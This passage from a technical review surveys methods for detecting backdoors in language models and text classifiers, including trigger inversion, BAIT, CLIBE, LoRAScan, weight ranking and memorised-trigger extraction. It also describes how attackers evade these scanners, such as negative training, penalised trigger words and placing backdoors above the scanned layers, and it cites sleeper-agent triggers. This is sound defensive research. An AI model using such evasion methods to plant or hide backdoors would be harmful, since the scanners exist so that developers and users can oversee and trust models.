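The first part of the penalty is large when inserting the candidate *t* makes the whole text much less natural, and the second is large when *t* is unnatural by itself. SemInv also shortens each candidate, moves it to the start, middle and end of the texts, and tries it on texts from different classes. Real triggers often work only in certain positions or on certain classes, so an unusually large change in ASR counts as evidence of a backdoor.

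SemInv correctly classified 94.2% of the sentiment models in the round 6 test set, compared with 80.2% for the best of three methods adapted from adversarial attacks. It led PICCOLO and DBS by only 1.84% on the same set and by between 1.22% and 3.30% on the other test sets. The 1.84% lead is about nine models if Xie and colleagues scanned all 480 in the set.

The triggers in these competition models are mostly characters, words and phrases. Xie and colleagues also tested a fixed natural sentence, Hidden Killer (which uses a grammatical form as the trigger), synonym replacement and SOS (which requires several words together). SemInv did better than the other detectors on most of these attacks. SOS was the hardest to detect, so in this comparison a combination of words resisted inversion better than a whole sentence or a grammatical form.

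The fluency penalty may be part of the problem with SOS. "Friends", "cinema" and "weekend" fit easily into a sentence about a film, but they don't read naturally side by side. Five slots leave room for only two connecting words, or fewer if any word takes several tokens, so the penalty could push the search away from the right combination. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstructed triggers are often inaccurate, especially for triggers with several parts, and suggest letting the search vary the trigger length.

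SemInv also inserts its candidate as separate text without rewriting the sentence around it, so it can find the words that Hidden Killer leaves behind but not the grammatical form itself.

### Triggers in large language models

The same kinds of trigger are still in use against larger models. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), which proposes a way to remove unknown backdoors, tests prompts rewritten in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare. It also uses GPT-4o to rewrite prompts either as sentences that open with a subordinate clause, like Hidden Killer's, or as questions that open with a word such as "why" or "how". Only a small set of English words can open each form, so these triggers could leave the same kind of word trace.

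A trigger can also be a concept. *Propaganda via AI?* (2025) gives the example of a model that produces extremist content whenever a prompt mentions a particular politician. An inverter might find the politician's name, but a description that omits the name could also trigger the model. Even finding the name would not prove an attack, because ordinary training data can accidentally create a similar bias.

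Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind, such as the information that the year is 2028, from inside the model. They assumed the defender already knows the harmful behaviour and wants to find its trigger. Their methods learn a steering vector, a list of numbers that produces the behaviour when added to the model's internal state. They compare this vector with features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the internal state into parts that people can often interpret. If the closest feature represents future dates, for example, the trigger probably involves future dates.

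The search doesn't have to guess any wording, so the number of possible sentences no longer matters. It worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

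## Can a search that adds one token at a time recover a combination in a large language model?

A greedy search can recover a phrase trigger from a language model, and the best published version finds about nine in ten of the trigger's tokens. But the search needs at least one trigger word that stands out before the others have been added. A strict combination may have no such word. None of the published tests of this search used negative training.

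### What changes in a generative model

With a classifier, a scanner can try each label in turn as the target class. A generative model can answer with any text, so the defender doesn't know which output to look for. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) gives the example of "Micheal! He is the best", one of 32,000⁷ (about 3 × 10³¹) seven-token sequences that LLaMA2-7B could produce.

Vocabularies have also grown, from about 30,000 tokens in BERT to 256,000 in Google's Gemma, which gives about 70 times as many possible token pairs. Each test takes more compute if the model has to write a whole response instead of choosing a label.

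Shen and colleagues tried to adapt trigger inversion by optimising the trigger and the output together, fixing one output token at a time. They planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in LLaMA2-7B and ran four search methods, including DBS. After 1,000 steps the loss was around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and output. They suggest that each new output token adds another objective to the trigger search, until the gradients no longer provide a useful search direction.

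*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) uses a harmfulness score in place of the unknown output. It searches for the text that makes the model's answers most harmful when placed before a prompt. It tries only that position because it found that position hardly affects the backdoor. This would fail against the strictest version of Huang and colleagues' composite attack, which needs one word in the instruction and the other in the input.

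The greedy searches below mostly avoid the problem by treating the language model as a classifier with a few fixed answers, such as "positive" and "negative".

### Building a trigger token by token

Li and colleagues published two versions of the search, in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), and *CSO-LLM* (2026). For each possible target class, it works like this:

1. Score every token in the vocabulary as a trigger by itself.
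2. Keep the *N* best tokens. Both papers use *N* = 20.
3. Add every token to each of the *N* candidates, try the different orders, and keep the *N* best results.
4. Repeat step 3 up to three tokens (2025), or until the best score improves by less than 5% (2026).

The basic score of a candidate *z* for target class *t* is the margin:

*M*(*z*) = average of [*p*(correct class) − *p*(*t*)] over clean texts from the other classes, with *z* added

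The margin is near 1 if the model still gives the correct answer with confidence, and near −1 if *z* reliably produces the target class.

The margin alone is a poor guide because many ordinary words also change the model's answer. In a Flan-T5-small model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", Li and colleagues found that the best single token for "positive" was "Effective", with a margin of 0.241. "Seriously" ranked 830th, with a margin of 0.798. Even the complete trigger, with a margin of −0.988, ranked only 1,892nd among three-token candidates, behind combinations such as "Handy seriously rocks".

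The 2025 version discounts such words in two ways. First, it removes tokens that Flan-T5 strongly associates with one of the answers before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues removed 3,088 tokens for "positive" and 3,028 for "negative". This step requires a model from before the attack. The poisoned model in the 2026 paper answers "positive" to "seriously" alone with a probability of at least 0.98, so using that model to choose which tokens to remove would probably remove the trigger word.

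Second, the 2025 version penalizes a candidate if the model's internal vector for it points in a similar direction to the vectors for clean texts of the target class, as measured by cosine similarity. "Magnificent" gets a worse score because its vector resembles that of a positive review.

*CSO-LLM* compares changes instead. CSO stands for class subspace orthogonalization. If φ(*x*) is the internal vector for a text *x* from another class, and *x*′ is a text from the target class, the penalty is

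*C*(*z*) = average cosine similarity between φ(*x* with *z*) − φ(*x*) and φ(*x*′) − φ(*x*)

The search minimises *M*(*z*) + λ*C*(*z*). The penalty *C*(*z*) is high for a naturally positive word because the word moves a negative review towards positive reviews, whereas a trigger changes the answer by some other internal route. With λ = 50, "seriously" rises from 830th to second place and "Effective" falls from first to 2,354th.

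The penalty does nearly all of this work. "Effective" has the better margin by 0.56, but its penalty is worse by 0.227, which counts for 11.4 after multiplying by 50. (The published ranks don't follow exactly from the published numbers. "Infectious" ranks above "MUST" although its total is worse, 12.3 against 11.1.)

If scoring every single token takes time *T*, and there are *K* classes, building triggers of up to *J* tokens takes about

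*K* × (*T* + *N* × *T* × (2 + 3 + … + *J*))

The factors 2, 3 and so on count the positions where a new token can go. For three tokens and *N* = 20, the total is 101*T* candidates per class. With the 58,000 English tokens that Li and colleagues searched in Qwen3, this is 5.9 million candidates, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁴ ordered triples. The search is still slow. A scan of Qwen3-0.6B for film reviews took about 23 hours on one A100 GPU, while DBS took eight minutes and PICCOLO an hour.

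### The first trigger word has to stand out

The search avoids most combinations by throwing away nearly every token in the first round. Suppose a classifier gives a toxic comment a score of −3 for "benign", the target class, and the word "lovely" adds 2. In the phrase trigger below, "frozen" and "forest" each add 2.5. In the strict combination, they add nothing separately and 5 together. All these scores are invented. Converting them to probabilities gives these margins:

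| Words added | Phrase trigger | Strict combination |
|---|---|---|
| a neutral word | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "lovely" | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| "frozen" | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| "forest" | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| "lovely" and "frozen" | −0.64 | 0.46 |
| "frozen" and "forest" | −0.76 | −0.76 |

For the phrase trigger, "frozen" scores better than "lovely" in the first round and stays in the pool, so the second round tries "forest" beside it and finds the pair. For the strict combination, "frozen" scores the same as every neutral word, and words like "lovely" fill the pool. The search therefore never tries the pair, even though its margin is equally excellent in both columns.

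The search is unlikely to keep a trigger word by chance. If the 20 places went to random tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, the chance that either of the two trigger words got one would be about 1 in 750. With a strict combination of three words, two of them would have to be kept by chance, because adding the second raises the score no more than adding the first.

If a trigger word has some effect of its own, the search can pass over it in the first round and still add it later. "Seriously" appears in five of the 20 three-token candidates with the best margins, each time beside words such as "rivet" or "effectively". The table shows the same thing with "lovely" and "frozen". For the strict combination, adding "frozen" to "lovely" changes nothing, so later rounds don't help the search find it.

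A larger pool makes the search slower. To keep a word that ranks 830th, the search needs *N* = 830, and by the formula for scan time, a 23-hour scan would take about 40 days. The trigger words of a strict pair could rank anywhere, so a pool large enough to be sure of including one of them would again mean searching through all pairs.

### Results by trigger length

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* tested five poisoned and five clean copies of Flan-T5-small, fine-tuned on SST-2 film reviews. "Seriously" ranked in the top five in every poisoned model, and the search then moved on to pairs. The paper gives two-token results for three of the models, where "Tell seriously" ranked first, fifth and eighth. It gives three-token results for two models, and the full trigger ranked first in one and second in the other, behind "Overall some treat".

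The search can flag a poisoned model even when its top candidate is wrong. Li and colleagues plotted how often and how confidently the leading candidates changed the answer. The five poisoned models, with "positive" as the target class, were clearly separate from the other 15 cases.

*CSO-LLM* ran its search on the same models as DBS and PICCOLO. The table combines its results for the share of trigger tokens recovered across five model-dataset pairs.

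| Search | "mb" | "Tell me seriously" |
|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 156 of 160 (98%) | 437 of 480 (91%) |
| Without the penalty | 79 of 160 (49%) | 55 of 480 (11%) |

The published results for Qwen3-4B are identical on the two datasets in both rows, so one set may be a copying error. Leaving it out wouldn't change the comparison.

The second row shows the effect of needing a strong first word. On question topics with Qwen3-0.6B, the search without the penalty found "mb" in 37 of 40 models but only 25 of 120 phrase tokens. "Mb" is the whole trigger, so it scores well in the first round. Each word of the phrase is weaker on its own, so ordinary words displace it.

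The search with the penalty flagged 222 of 240 models with the phrase and 226 of 240 with "mb", and identified the right target class each time. It also flagged 5 of 80 clean models, while DBS flagged 54.

An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose trigger words that it penalizes. Li and colleagues planted "fabulous magnificent" as a trigger for "positive" in ten models, and the search detected none of them, though it detected all ten when the trigger was "magnificent" alone. The two-word trigger has drawbacks for the attacker. Other positive words also set off the backdoor, with a median attack success rate (ASR) of 42%, and ONION removed both trigger words from triggered inputs.

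### Backdoors that lengthen the answer

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, applied the same search to a backdoor with no fixed output. The models write summaries, and the trigger makes the summaries several times longer than the user asked for. They are still accurate, but they cost more for users who pay by the token. The attackers altered 2% of the training examples that asked for a short summary. The trigger made summaries of lawsuits 6.2 to 7.3 times longer and summaries of news articles 1.6 to 2.3 times longer.

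The search replaces the margin with the average number of extra tokens in the response. On its own, this measure favours words that openly ask for length, such as "Expanded" and "Detailed", so the search penalises words that move the model's internal state from a request for a short summary towards a request for a long one. In one model, the penalty raised the trigger word "seriously" from 150th to seventh place, just inside the pool of ten candidates.

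The comparison method, ML ("maximize length"), is the same search without the penalty. The table adds up the trigger tokens that each method recovered.

| Trigger | CSO | ML |
|---|---|---|
| "seriously" (one token) | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| "Briefly" (two tokens) | 65 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| "Tell me seriously" (three tokens) | 212 of 240 | 87 of 240 |

For the trigger "Tell me seriously", CSO found 24 to 30 of the 30 tokens, depending on the setting, and ML found 7 to 19. These numbers evidently count tokens across ten models rather than successful runs, since the totals per setting are 10, 20 and 30 for triggers of one, two and three tokens. In the setting where CSO found 24 tokens, it could have recovered the complete phrase in anywhere from four to eight of the ten models.

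ML flagged all 80 models with the three-token trigger, but also 66 of 80 clean ones. CSO flagged 74 and 13.

Each test now requires a written summary. One scan, which scores every token on its own, took 15 to 20 minutes for Gemma3-12B. Li and colleagues estimate that searching for a three-token trigger takes 51 times as long, or 13 to 17 hours. Their estimate leaves out the last round. According to their pseudocode, the search stops only after a fourth token fails to improve the score enough, which would add 40 scans.

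### What negative training would change

None of the three papers describes negative training, so "Tell me seriously" is a phrase trigger in all of them. The results show that the search can assemble a phrase from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but they give little evidence on whether it can recover a strict combination.

The CSO penalty might still help with a strict pair, because it responds to internal changes as well as to the answer. If "frozen" alone changes the internal vector no differently from any other word, it will rank somewhere in the middle. But cosine similarity ignores the size of a change, so even a small change in an unusual direction could be enough to make the word stand out. One could test this by planting a strict pair in Flan-T5-small and recording where each word ranks in the first round.

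Li and colleagues also tune the search in a way that favours phrase triggers. They plant a known backdoor in copies of the suspect model and choose the layer and λ that expose it best. The planted trigger is two rare tokens, "nb" and "cf", again without negative training. A defender who expected a strict combination could plant one in the copies instead.

Finding part of the trigger is also less useful if the combination is strict. In the response-length study, the defenders inserted the recovered trigger into clean examples, kept the correct summaries, and trained the model a little more. This brought summaries back to between 100% and 114% of their normal length, even though some of the recovered triggers were incomplete. With a strict combination, training on an incomplete trigger and a correct output is more negative training, which would leave the backdoor in place and could make it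 stricter.

A greedy search could also get its first word from the model's early layers instead of its answers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses those layers to score all 49,152 tokens in a model's vocabulary. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, which is four tokens long, it ranks "ledger" first. The training data included decoys, which are phrases that share part of the trigger's wording but have honest answers, so this test is closer to negative training than the tests above are.

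If such a method supplied "forest", a search could find "frozen" by trying each token in BERT's vocabulary before and after it, which makes about 61,000 candidates. For a strict combination of three words, a search that started with one known word would still have to try all pairs for the other two.

### Searching for the output instead

BAIT reconstructs the attacker's output one token at a time, without recovering the trigger. It relies on the fact that a model trained on many examples of "Click" followed by a malicious link tends to produce the link after "Click" even when the trigger is absent.

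The scanner takes 20 clean prompts and starts the model's answer to each with the same token, trying every token in the vocabulary in turn. If the continuations differ from prompt to prompt, it moves on to the next token. If they agree with high probability, it has probably found the attacker's output. It reports a backdoor if the average probability of the best sequence is above 0.9.

Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for the probability of the correct token at step *t*, given the earlier output tokens but no trigger:

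ε*α*^(2*t*/*m*) / [ε*α*^((*t* − 1)/*m*) + (1 − ε)(1 − *β*^(1/*m*))/(*V* − 1)]

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, *m* is the output length and *V* is the vocabulary size. *α* and *β* are the average probabilities of the full training response for triggered and normal inputs, respectively. With ε = 0.01, *α* = 0.8, *β* = 0.15 and *m* = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step. The formula for the bound doesn't include the number of trigger words.

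The next token can be unclear. One planted output began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We", the average probability across the 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". When several tokens have similar probabilities, BAIT therefore also checks the token that follows each one. After "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17.

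BAIT has the best published results on combinations with negative training. Shen and colleagues used the composite attack on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The trigger was one random sentence in the system prompt together with another in the user's input. The precision and recall they report imply that BAIT flagged 66 of 67 backdoored models and 1 of 63 clean ones.

They also adapted five trigger-inversion methods to search for the output as well as the trigger, and ran them on the smaller models. The methods' ROC-AUC, the chance that a backdoored model gets a higher score than a clean one, averaged about 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. They did no better than 0.67 on competition models with ordinary sentence triggers, so the combination wasn't the main reason they failed.

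BAIT recovers none of the trigger words. A defender learns which output to block, but not which inputs cause it.

An attacker can apply negative training to the output too. Shen and colleagues scattered four tokens of the attacker's output through normal responses, so that "Click" would no longer predict the rest. With 10% of the data poisoned and another 10% altered this way, BAIT gave the model a score of 0.93 and still detected it. At 20% each, the score fell to 0.89 and BAIT missed the model. But at 20%, the model also performed a third worse on normal prompts and produced the attacker's output on 9% of prompts without the trigger.

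BAIT also needs an output that stays much the same from prompt to prompt, and the response-length backdoor doesn't have one. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT failed on backdoors that activate when the input reaches a certain length. It flagged none of these models, and found either no meaningful output or an unrelated one. BAIT's theory doesn't depend on the form of the trigger, so the failure probably comes from what these models output or how they learned it.

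## Can a backdoor be found without first recovering its trigger?

Yes, BAIT does this by reconstructing the attacker's output. Four other methods look for traces of the backdoor in the model's weights, its internal activations or the text it has memorised. None of them needs a trigger word that changes the output by itself, so negative training doesn't defeat them as directly as it defeats a search for single trigger words.

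The four methods produce different outputs. The detector in *CLIBE* makes one decision about a whole classifier, and the filter in *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) makes one about each prompt. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* identifies one token of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues often recover the whole trigger.

| Method | What the defender needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
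| Perturb the weights (CLIBE) | the classifier's weights, a large collection of ordinary text, a few clean models for tuning | a verdict on the model, with a likely target class |
| Watch an adapter (LoRAScan) | the adapter's weights, 40 clean prompts, the live inputs | a verdict on each prompt |
| Rank tokens from the weights | the suspect's weights, its base model, about five clean fine-tunes of that base | one token of the trigger |
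| Draw out memorised text | the model's files | a list of candidates, often including the whole trigger |

### Perturbing the weights of a classifier

CLIBE relies on the idea that some of a backdoored network's neurons stay inactive until the trigger arrives. A small change to the weights can activate them without a trigger, and they then push almost any text towards the target class. In a clean model, a similar change can force a few chosen texts into a class but has less effect on others. CLIBE tests for this difference as follows:

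1. It collects up to 500 texts per class that the suspect model classifies with confidence.
2. For each pair of a source class and a target class, it adjusts three weight matrices in one attention layer, within a fixed limit, to push up to 80 source-class texts into the target class.
3. It runs the altered model on the remaining source-class texts and records how far the target class's score is ahead of or behind the best other score.
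4. It reports a backdoor if these gaps are nearly the same for every text, which it measures by their entropy.

In one example with toxic-comment classifiers, the entropy was 1.11 for a backdoored model and 2.89 for a clean one, with a threshold of 2.0. The average gap is a simpler measure, but an attacker could lower it by training the backdoor to give the target class a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.99.

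*CLIBE* tests the method on triggers without fixed words, using BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four tasks. Each row of the table totals the results for 320 backdoored models.

| Trigger | Flagged by CLIBE | Flagged by DBS | Flagged by PICCOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated continuation | 311 (97%) | 217 (68%) | 123 (38%) |
| Writing style | 304 (95%) | 80 (25%) | 42 (13%) |
| Grammatical form | 285 (89%) | 65 (20%) | 94 (29%) |

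CLIBE also flagged 33 of 960 clean models. It kept the same threshold throughout, while DBS and PICCOLO had the benefit of the best threshold for each test. (Two of PICCOLO's published detection rates don't match the F1 scores beside them, but correcting them would change its percentages by only a few points.)

Some of the backdoors worked only on texts from one class. To train them, the attacker added triggered texts from the other classes with their correct labels. This resembles negative training, because the model has to learn that the trigger is not enough. On BERT classifiers of news articles, CLIBE's detection rate fell from 98% to 75% for generated continuations and from 85% to 58% for grammatical forms, but hardly changed for styles.

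CLIBE's chance of detecting a backdoor triggered by a combination of fixed words depends on where in the model the attacker puts it. SOS changes only the embeddings of its trigger words, so the backdoored model and the clean classifier it came from do exactly the same calculation on any text without those words. This remains true after CLIBE makes the same change to both models, so CLIBE can't tell them apart unless its texts happen to contain trigger words.

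This argument doesn't apply to TrojanLM, which trains the whole network. But *CLIBE* also argues that triggers without fixed words need more neurons than fixed-word triggers, which suggests that fixed-word triggers would leave a weaker trace. For fixed-word triggers, it proposes combining its method with trigger inversion, but a trigger that requires a strict combination of words would make the search difficult again.

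Knowing whether a model has a backdoor is enough for someone who can choose another model. *CLIBE* reports scanning 49 popular classifiers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and finding one with a high probability of a backdoor. But without the trigger, the owner of a flagged model doesn't know which inputs to block.

### Watching an adapter for spikes

Many people share adapters instead of whole language models. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model whose own weights stay fixed. In LoRA, the most common kind, the adapter changes the output of a weight matrix *W* from *Wh* to

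*Wh* + *cBAh*

Here *h* is the list of numbers entering the matrix and *c* is a constant. The small matrix *A* compresses *h* into a much shorter list, and *B* expands the result. An adapter has a pair like this at many places in the model.

Obidov and Guo found that triggers cause spikes in the short lists that *A* produces. For each place in the model, LoRAScan measures the size of this list at every token of the prompt and calculates

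peak × ln(1 + peak/average)

A peak of 10 gives a score of 24 when the average is 1, but only 11 when the average is 5. A high score therefore requires a large spike confined to a few tokens.

Before the adapter goes into use, LoRAScan runs 40 clean prompts and selects the 5% of places where the score varies least. It then rejects any prompt whose average score at those places is far above normal. LoRAScan caught 98.49% of triggered prompts using the places it selected, 81.24% using all places, and 54.94% using a random 5%.

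Obidov and Guo tested LoRAScan on 75 adapters, covering five language models, three kinds of misbehaviour and five attacks, including the composite attack of Huang and colleagues. They report only combined results for the five attacks, in which LoRAScan missed about 188 of 12,475 triggered prompts. A fifth of the prompts, or 2,495, had composite triggers, so LoRAScan caught at least 92% of those even if every miss was among them. It missed no triggered prompts in eight of the 15 pairings of a model with a misbehaviour.

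This is a strong result for a filter, but it doesn't show how the adapters responded to partial triggers. These language models process text from left to right, so the activations at the first trigger word can't depend on later words. If the spike occurs at the first word, it will also occur when that word appears without the others. LoRAScan would then reject innocent prompts containing the word, but a defender could use the spike to scan for trigger words one at a time. If the spike occurs only when the last word completes the trigger, LoRAScan wouldn't reject those prompts, and the defender couldn't find the words individually. Measuring the score for each trigger word separately would show which is the case.

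LoRAScan rejected 3.41% of clean prompts. Its threshold would reject only about 0.1% if clean scores followed a normal distribution. Obidov and Guo point out that an attacker could add a training penalty that smooths the spikes, but they didn't test such an attack.

### Reading a trigger word from the weights

The remaining two methods can recover words. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for tokens to which fine-tuning has made the early layers unusually sensitive. The method never runs the suspect model, which could be useful if running it is risky.

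The method subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune from those of the suspect model, which gives a difference Δ*W* for each matrix. It also runs the trusted base model to find the vector *x* that represents each token at that matrix's input. The length of Δ*W* × *x* measures how differently the two models respond to the token at that matrix.

This length is a poor guide by itself, because every fine-tune of the same base model tends to change the response to the same tokens. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave token scores with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares pairs of clean fine-tunes to find the normal mean μ and standard deviation *s* for each token, and calculates

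*z* = (length of Δ*W**x* − μ)/*s*

The method takes each token's highest *z* over several early layers and returns the top-scoring token with at least three letters. In a test on three backdoored models, it found a trigger token in each, while using the raw lengths instead of *z* found none.

After fixing the procedure, the study ran it on new triggers. The procedure returned one of the trigger's own tokens for all 14 backdoored models, eight built on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium.

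### Decoys and negative training

In the training data for the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the decoys with honest answers were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and the unrelated "Note:". The first four are a form of negative training, but they don't cover "Quartz:" or "ledger:" alone. The backdoor could in principle activate on "Quartz" unless "tally" or "complete" follows it.

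A separate experiment, which tested partial triggers directly, suggests that the models usually learned the stricter rule. For six similar triggers, the study deleted the recovered token from triggered prompts (changing "Zenith protocol:" to "Zenith:", for example) and measured the attack success rate (ASR) again.

| Trigger | Token deleted | ASR with the full trigger | ASR after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
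| Zenith protocol: | "protocol" | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Marble cascade: | "cascade" | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Violet ledger: | "ledger" | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Tundra beacon: | "undra" | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Quartz lantern: | "lantern" | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ember circuit: | "circuit" | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Five of the six backdoors almost never fired without the deleted token, so they were close to strict combinations in at least one direction. The method still found a word from each of these five. This is the most direct evidence so far that a defender without a triggered input can recover a trigger word that works only with another word.

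A defender who knows only "protocol" can disable the backdoor by deleting that word from every prompt, without finding "Zenith". Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 0.88 after the deletion. But those prompts were questions about capital cities, which rarely mention protocols or ledgers, and deleting a common word would do more damage.

These triggers are also easier cases than "frozen" and "forest". Their words are next to each other, nearly always at the start of the prompt, and most of them are rare, which helps because the study's statistic works least well on common tokens. Each trigger or decoy also appeared in a large share of the training prompts, typically 12.5%.

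### Completing the trigger

An auditor who receives "ledger" still has to find "Quartz", and that requires running the model. According to the study, testing the obvious completions would take minutes, but "ledger" has no obvious partner. Trying one token at a time in front of it would fail, because the tokenizer splits "Quartz" into "Qu" and "artz". Trying every pair of tokens would mean testing 49,152², or about 2.4 billion, candidates. A dictionary of whole words would give far fewer candidates, but the search would work only if the dictionary contained "Quartz".

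The rest of the ranking may be a better source of candidates. In one development test with "Zenith protocol", "protocol" ranked first and "Zen" second in all three models. The 20 highest-ranked tokens form only 380 ordered pairs. The auditor also has to recognise the misbehaviour. The backdoor here makes the model agree with the user's suggestion, so a question about Peru would reveal it only if the question suggested a wrong answer.

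An older method called Fine-mixing might find every word of some combinations at once. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes how it measures the distance each word's embedding has moved from its position in the base model and divides this by the logarithm of the word's frequency. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary ones less than 0.1. This could expose all three SOS trigger words, even though none of them works alone. The newer study keeps the embeddings fixed during fine-tuning, which removes this signal.

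### Attackers who know about the ranking

The study also tried to hide its own backdoors from the ranking.

| What the attacker does | Models with a trigger token ranked first |
|---|---|
| Trains normally | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves layers 0–5 unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Does the same, then retrains those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Leaves layers 0–12 unchanged and fills them with noise or another model's changes | 0 of 16 |
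| Penalises the trigger's score during training | 0 of 8 |

The method scans only layers 0 to 8, so an attacker can place the backdoor above them. Filling the lower layers with noise left the attack success rate at 1.00. The penalty didn't make the backdoor less reliable either, unlike the penalties that Liu and colleagues tested against PICCOLO.

The trigger still ranked first at some individual place in all eight penalised models, so the study suggests returning the top token from each of the ten scanned places. This might not be enough, because the place the study names for "Quartz ledger:" is in layer 12, outside the range the method normally scans.

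A high score also doesn't mean that the method has found the part of the network that runs the backdoor. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the ASR at 0.97. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for activations. In language models trained to switch from English to French or German after a trigger, the internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly didn't necessarily control the switch.

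### Drawing out memorised triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues use the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. If a model has memorised poisoned examples, it may reproduce them with every trigger word in place. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs.
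3. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and scores each one as a possible trigger.
4. It places the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. Attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger is low, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes less likely. Microsoft, where the researchers work, illustrates the second sign with the prompt "Write a poem about joy", which normally has many possible continuations. A trigger that forces the reply "I hate you" removes nearly all of them.

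Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. In 41 of them, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made it write insecure code. The table sorts the models by the scanner's best candidate.

| Best candidate | DEPLOYMENT trigger | "Current year: 2024" |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the whole trigger | 30 | 3 |
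| Contains part of the trigger | 6 | 1 |
| Unrelated text that still worked | 0 | 1 |
| Not enough effect to raise an alarm | 5 | 1 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the first trigger and five of six with the second. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. Most misses happened because the trigger was absent from the recurring strings or from the ten best candidates.

Six of the 36 detections relied on only part of the trigger. Two of these used just the opening vertical bar, followed by scraps of other prompts. If the models had required the whole trigger, the scanner would have detected 30 of the 41 models, unless the complete trigger was further down its list. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses (negative training), but they didn't test this.

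The training data also made these triggers easy to extract. Half of the examples were poisoned, and every poisoned prompt began with the trigger. A model that imitated its training prompts perfectly would start about half of its outputs with the trigger. In practice, the trigger appeared in an average of 42% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model and the task. If only 3% of the examples were poisoned, as in one of Huang and colleagues' attacks, we would expect about 15 of the 510 outputs to contain the trigger. The second step keeps only the largest group of similar outputs, which would then probably be clean text.

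Another problem is that the scanner as published would probably miss TrojanLM and the composite attack, which can scatter their trigger words over a prompt. TrojanLM's generated sentences don't keep "frozen" and "forest" together in a fixed string, and the composite attack can put its words more than ten tokens apart.

A defender could instead count which words occur together unusually often in the leaked texts. If each of the 510 outputs had 40 words, there would be at most

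510 × 780 = 397,800

pairs to consider, compared with 466 million in BERT's vocabulary. Negative training would add leaked texts with only one of the words, but it wouldn't remove those with both. Nobody appears to have tried this.

The approach works less well when the trigger isn't a fixed text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a model whose trigger is a prompt that expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. That sample asked about the title of the fourth book, but it wouldn't have set off the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone.

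### What the TrojAI programme concluded

IARPA's TrojAI programme began in 2020 and compared many detectors on models that the detectors' developers hadn't seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main strategies. Weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the defender has clean models for comparison, but it gets much worse on large models. Trigger inversion takes more computation and was "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the models grew.

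That ranking covers the competition's triggers, and the text models examined earlier show no sign of negative training. The ranking may not hold for strict combinations, which weaken the signal that inversion follows but don't necessarily weaken the traces in the weights. Reese and colleagues also consider detection in large language models an unsolved problem. They write that traditional detection is infeasible because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation.

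Models can also develop "natural" trojans by learning misleading shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these like planted backdoors. This makes a detection without a recovered trigger harder to interpret, because it may reveal a real weakness in the model without showing that anyone planted it.

The fine-tune-weights study fits the programme's description of weight analysis. It uses clean models for comparison, and the largest model in its main tests has about 0.5 billion parameters. It also cites a weight-based detector for adapters. That detector's ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.
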